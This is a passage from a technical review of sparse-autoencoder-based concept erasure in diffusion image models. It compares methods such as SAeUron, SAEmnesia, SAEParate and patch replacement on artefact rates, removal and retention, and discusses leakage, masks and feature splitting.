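Cassano and colleagues propose patch replacement as a remedy. The method uses the SAE to mark the grid positions that contain the object, then overwrites the activation vector at each one with the vector from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same picture at the same step. Every vector therefore comes from the model's own computation, and there is no strength to tune because the method doesn't add or subtract a feature direction.

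As the last column of the table shows, artefacts became much rarer, but the improvement depended on the object. For SAeUron, the rate fell from 98% to 4% when erasing birds but only from 57% to 53% for dogs, and it stayed at 31% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute these differences to how well the SAE detects each object. Artefacts also occur outside the benchmark's stylised pictures. When SAEmnesia suppressed nudity in photorealistic pictures, 98% had artefacts, and patch replacement reduced this to 40%.

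Each replacement vector is normal on its own, but the vectors may be arranged unusually, such as one from the sky in the middle of a lawn. Cassano and colleagues compared the distributions of activation values, which can't reveal unusual arrangements, so these may account for some of the remaining artefacts.

The artefact rates come from Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, so the group also asked people. Eighteen annotators rated 150 pictures:

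| Rater | Unedited | SAEmnesia | SAEmnesia with patch replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 90.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 10.0% | 39.5% | 14.0% |

People and the model ranked the three conditions in the same order, but people found artefacts in more than twice as many SAEmnesia pictures as the model did. The true rates for the strong edits may therefore be well above those in the first table. In a second study, 26 people made 1,183 judgements on pairs of pictures. They preferred patch replacement 885 times, preferred SAEmnesia 42 times and rated both pictures bad 231 times, so replacement often fails too.

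Removal rates don't account for these artefacts, because the classifier counts an object as removed whenever it no longer recognises it. A grey blob therefore counts as a success. SAEmnesia's removal rate is 94.7%, but about half its pictures have artefacts. If both figures describe the same pictures, only 45% to 50% are free of both the object and artefacts. Patch replacement has a slightly lower removal rate, 91.4%, but 76% to 85% of its pictures are free of both. SAEmnesia would do much worse by the human ratings.

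*PEAK* (2026) also avoids editing activations during image generation. It uses SAE features to guide retraining of the diffusion model, suppressing the target's features while keeping the others close to their original values. This changes the model at every denoising step, so it can't replace a one-step edit.

### What this means for one step

All these results come from suppression edits, and none comes from editing a single step in a longer run. The Stable Diffusion pipelines repeat the edit over many steps. SDXL Turbo can make a picture in one step, but then there is no later step to repair damage from the edit. The artefact rates therefore indicate a risk for one-step edits but don't measure how large it is.

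We can't estimate the one-step risk by dividing the window's damage by the number of steps. *SharedSAE* gives a formula for how small edits add up:

$$\Delta_{final} \approx \sum_{k} \Phi_k U_k$$

Here $U_k$ is the change that the edit makes to the noisy picture at step $k$, and the matrix $\Phi_k$ describes how the remaining steps transform a small change. For a one-step edit, the formula has only one term. In a window edit, side effects add up if they point in the same direction at every step and partly cancel if they point in different directions. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it may fail at the edit strengths that cause artefacts.

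### Whether milder edits are enough

These edits may have been too strong, but in a horse example from Cassano and colleagues, weaker multipliers left traces of the horse and stronger ones produced severe artefacts. A better SAE might work with weaker multipliers. Kim and colleagues tested this with SAEParate, an SAE trained to keep concepts apart. They removed combinations such as dogs in a cartoon style, and measured how well the model could still draw pictures that share only the object or only the style.

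| Multiplier | Target removed | Related pictures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 61.4% | 88.0% |
| −3 | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| −5 | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| −11 | 96.8% | 83.5% |

Most of the gain in removal comes by a multiplier of −5, and more negative multipliers reduce retention relatively little. For removing whole objects, the best settings were milder. Kim and colleagues chose a multiplier between −0.1 and −1 for 18 of the 20 objects, and removed 95% of the targets overall. Cassano and colleagues list multipliers from −1 to −30 for SAeUron and SAEmnesia. The scales aren't strictly comparable, since each multiplier is also multiplied by the feature's average value, but the difference between the ranges is large.

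This supports using better features at lower strengths. It doesn't show that the edited pictures are clean, because Kim and colleagues report neither an artefact rate nor the share of activations that were out of distribution. Their main image-quality score covers pictures of concepts they wanted to keep.

An edit strength that is mild over a window of steps can easily be too weak at a single step. *SharedSAE* edits four blocks at all 50 steps and limits the relative size of the change at each step to 0.2. By the DDIM calculation, a single-step edit must be at least 8 times as strong to match one applied over a 20-step window. To match a window edit made at the 0.2 limit, it would need a relative change of at least 1.6, which is larger than the activation itself. The exact figure depends on the sampler and noise schedule.

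### Edits that leak away

Some edits fail because the model gets the original information by another route. Even if an edit removed every trace of a dog from a U-Net's bottleneck, the up path could still reconstruct the dog from the skip connections. An edit that fails this way does very little until you make it extremely strong.

Tinaz and colleagues suspect both the skip connections and the unedited empty-prompt pass, and their predictions show that both routes contain layout information. At the first denoising step, they could predict the rough layout from both the down-path block and the bottleneck, and from both the prompted and empty-prompt passes, though predictions from the empty-prompt pass were less accurate.

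However, the network may not use everything a researcher can read from its activations. Haas and colleagues' bottleneck swaps, which left the backgrounds in place, are better evidence for the skip connections. The case against the empty pass is weaker, since under the guidance formula, leaving that pass unedited should strengthen a small edit.

Leakage through the skip connections also can't explain why layout edits stopped working after the early stage. Those connections are the same at every step, so the failure has more to do with when the model determines the layout.

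You could test for leakage at the first denoising step by starting two runs from the same noise, one with a prompt that puts the dog on the left and one with a prompt that puts it on the right. In separate trials, you would copy the second run's bottleneck activations, its skip activations, or both into the first run. If the dog moves only when you copy both, the skip connections are blocking the bottleneck edit. The first run would keep its own prompt throughout, because the up path's cross-attention could otherwise move the dog by itself.

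Each remedy for leakage has a drawback. Editing the skip activations as well alters more of the network. You can edit in the up path, where the two routes have already joined, but features there may control finer details than you want. Raising the strength at the bottleneck is the simplest option, but it brings back the risk of artefacts.

### Whether transformers solve the problem

Tinaz and colleagues believe that moving to diffusion transformers would effectively solve the leakage. In a standard diffusion transformer, editing all the image tokens after a block affects everything the later blocks receive from the image.

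The prompt can still bring back a concept that an edit removes. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, each block updates image tokens and text tokens together. Kim and colleagues point out that if an edit removes a dog from the image tokens, the text tokens may reintroduce it. In a transformer that uses cross-attention instead, later blocks can attend to the original prompt again.

They ran a small test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, with the SAE after block 8 of 24:

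| SAE | Target object removed | Other objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as in SAeUron | 43.3% | 70.8% |
| SAEParate | 71.7% | 60.3% |

The removal rates need to be compared with how often the classifier fails on other objects. With the ordinary SAE, it failed to recognise the target in 43.3% of pictures and also failed on 29.2% of the other objects, a difference of only about 14 percentage points. For SAEParate, the difference is about 32 points.

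Kim and colleagues trained neither the diffusion model nor the classifier for this combination, so it wouldn't be fair to compare this result with the higher rates in Stable Diffusion v1.5. The test does show that removal can still be unreliable in a transformer without U-Net skip connections. *D-Scope*'s edits to single features in transformers also changed the area outside the mask.

### An edit that damages the picture without removing the object

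The SDXL Turbo SAE has the worst results in Cassano and colleagues' tests. The classifier failed to recognise the target object in only 13.9% of the edited pictures, and it also failed on 14.5% of the objects that the edit was supposed to preserve. The first figure is often described as a 14% removal rate, which may be too high, because the two figures are consistent with the edit removing no objects at all, even though 61% of the pictures had artefacts.

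A higher strength or a cleaner removal method is unlikely to help. Patch replacement reduced the artefacts to 8% but left the removal rate almost unchanged, at 14.4%. It uses the same features to mark the object, so probably either those features don't mark the right positions or this block doesn't control which object appears.

The choice of block may well explain why Baker got better results than Cassano and colleagues. Cassano and colleagues edited up.0.1, which Surkov and colleagues found to affect mainly colour and texture, while Baker edited down.2.1. Even if preservation was perfect, Baker's lowest and highest scores, 0.833 and 0.960, imply removal rates of at least 67% and 92%. The two studies used different tests and pictures, but the gap between their results is much too large to ignore.

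Better feature selection is therefore a convincing answer to the SDXL Turbo result, if it includes choosing the right block. The answer is less complete for single-feature edits, because Baker's methods could use several features and the best scores required searching for the right strength.

The formula that Cassano and colleagues print for the SDXL Turbo and G-SAE edits may also have a sign error, because it subtracts a negative multiple of the feature direction, which would strengthen the object. G-SAE removed 78% of its targets, so the code probably has the correct sign. A wrong sign couldn't explain why patch replacement failed, since that method doesn't use the formula.

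### Masks that miss part of the object

If a mask is too tight, the rest of the network may restore the object from the neighbouring positions. Widening the mask helped a lot with SAeUron's features, but the results for the other two pipelines suggest that this partly depends on the detector. Each cell gives the share of target objects removed, followed by the share of other objects that the classifier still recognised:

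| Mask | SAeUron | SAEmnesia | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected positions only | 49% / 96% | 78% / 96% | 93% / 95% |
| One position wider | 85% / 81% | 91% / 92% | 94% / 96% |
| Two positions wider | 89% / 85% | 94% / 85% | 92% / 85% |

G-SAE hardly benefits from a wider mask. If tight masks failed because objects extend beyond their visible outlines, a tight G-SAE mask should fail too, since all three pipelines run on the same diffusion model. SAeUron's features probably miss positions that G-SAE's features detect, so a better detector could make the edit both more effective and more local.

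Widening the mask even slightly makes the edit much larger. For an object that covers 4 by 4 positions, adding one position on every side makes the mask 6 by 6, so the number of edited positions rises from 16 to 36.

The choice of replacement also affects how many objects are removed. Using the same SAEmnesia mask, Cassano and colleagues removed 78% of the objects with random replacements, but only 60% when they replaced each marked vector with the nearest unmarked one. The nearest vectors seem likely to blend in better, but their positions may still contain information about the object.

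Masks based on SAE activity are least reliable early in the run. The marked positions are scattered while the picture is mostly noise, and gather around the object as denoising continues. For an early one-step edit that should stay in one region, drawing the mask from the finished unedited picture makes more sense. This works only if the layout stays the same, so it doesn't help with an edit meant to move the object.

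### Concepts split across several features

Even with the right block and mask, editing one feature may not be enough. Suppose an SAE represents a dog with three features that have values of 4, 3 and 3 and similar effects per unit. Turning off the first removes only 40% of the dog's representation, and the model may still draw the dog from the other two. Researchers call it feature splitting when an SAE spreads one concept over several features.

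Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, try to give each concept a single feature. They first train an ordinary SAE, then use the activation-contrast score to assign one feature to each concept. A second round of training uses labels taken from the prompts. When a concept is present, the training objective includes

$$-\log \sigma(v_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the assigned feature's score before TopK and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This term falls from 0.69 at $v_i = 0$ to 0.05 at $v_i = 3$, so training makes the assigned feature respond strongly to its concept.

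SAEmnesia uses one feature per object, so there is no need to search over combinations of features, and its paper reports 97% less searching for settings. The paper also reports a 9.22-point gain over SAeUron on objects, averaged over removal and the two kinds of retention. Since SAEmnesia averages 91.5%, that gain implies an average of 82.3% for SAeUron. However, Kim and colleagues list SAeUron scores that average 90.0%, and they got 89.4% when they retrained it. Against those figures, SAEmnesia's gain is only about two points. Having one feature per object is still an advantage for anyone who wants to edit just one feature.

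### Features shared by several concepts

A feature assigned to one concept can still respond to others. The SAEmnesia term above applies only when the concept is present, so it doesn't directly penalise a dog feature for responding to cats. A separate term discourages correlations between groups, such as objects and styles, but not between two objects. The general sparsity penalty helps somewhat because it discourages all feature activity.

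Kim and colleagues tested how well different SAEs separate overlapping concepts by removing one style-object combination at a time. They adapted SAEmnesia by giving each combination its own feature. Style consistency and object consistency measure how well the model preserves pictures that share either the style or the object of the target combination.

| SAE | Target removed | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated pictures preserved |
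|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% | 54.6% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

SAEmnesia changed only one feature but damaged most of the pictures in one related group and almost half of the unrelated pictures. The comparison favours SAEParate, because Kim and colleagues designed it and had to switch off one training term to adapt SAEmnesia. But it is good evidence that editing one supervised feature can still cause a lot of spill-over.

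SAEParate trains the SAE so that concepts share fewer features. It makes codes for the same concept more similar and codes for different concepts less similar, giving more weight to positions where cross-attention links the picture to the concept's name. It also adds a hidden layer to the encoder. In the tests on objects, no two concepts shared a selected feature. These changes made the SAE's reconstruction worse, with unexplained variance rising from 17.2% to 21.7% in a smaller training run.

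SAEParate also helps with very similar concepts. Kim and colleagues tried to remove golden retrievers while preserving 13 other breeds. An ordinary SAE removed 75% of the golden retrievers and left the other breeds recognisable only 33% of the time. SAEParate removed all the golden retrievers and left the other breeds recognisable 77% of the time. It needed labels only for "golden retriever" and "other breed".

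Spill-over can grow suddenly when you combine edits. As Kim and colleagues removed more objects with SAeUron, average retention fell from 87% with three objects to 18% with four and 5% with five. With five, removal rates were 98% to 100%, presumably because the model could hardly draw anything recognisable. SAEParate's retention was still 88% with five objects, although it removed some of them only about two-thirds of the time.

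Supervised features can greatly reduce sharing if the training objective penalises it, but you have to know in advance which concepts to separate. They also don't always make single-feature edits possible. SAEParate used one feature for each style but one to four for each object, and only 3 of the 20 objects needed just one.

### When something else takes the object's place

When *SharedSAE* suppressed the features for a horse or a motorcycle, the model sometimes drew a person in its place, with a similar shape and position. A classifier that looks only for horses would miss this kind of failure. According to the paper, the model sets the rough layout early and then fills the same space with a nearby concept.

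An edit can also remove an object but leave some of its attributes behind. In another example, erasing a green truck left its green colour in the background where the truck had been. The object's identity and its colour evidently have partly separate features, which is useful for recolouring an object but a problem for erasing it completely.

*SharedSAE* shows these as examples and doesn't report how often they happen. They come from edits made at every step. After a one-step suppression, the prompt for a horse still guides all the later steps, so the horse may be more likely to return than to turn into a person. To catch either outcome, you could run a general object detector on the edited and unedited pictures and compare the full lists of objects.

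A related problem is that a style may not have a small set of features to remove. *SharedSAE* tried to erase five styles, including watercolour and cyberpunk. Using 50 features per block instead of 10 weakened the styles further but didn't fully remove them. In cyberpunk pictures, the style is spread over neon signs, reflections, lighting and the distant street. Many of the relevant features are active so often that the selection procedure excludes them as too general.

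The edits worked much better on the prompts that *SharedSAE* had used to find the features. Cyberpunk and Monet pictures became neutral, and the other three styles faded. The paper concludes that the main difficulty is finding the right features. The result also means that a style feature can look much more effective than it is if you test it only on the prompts you used to select it.
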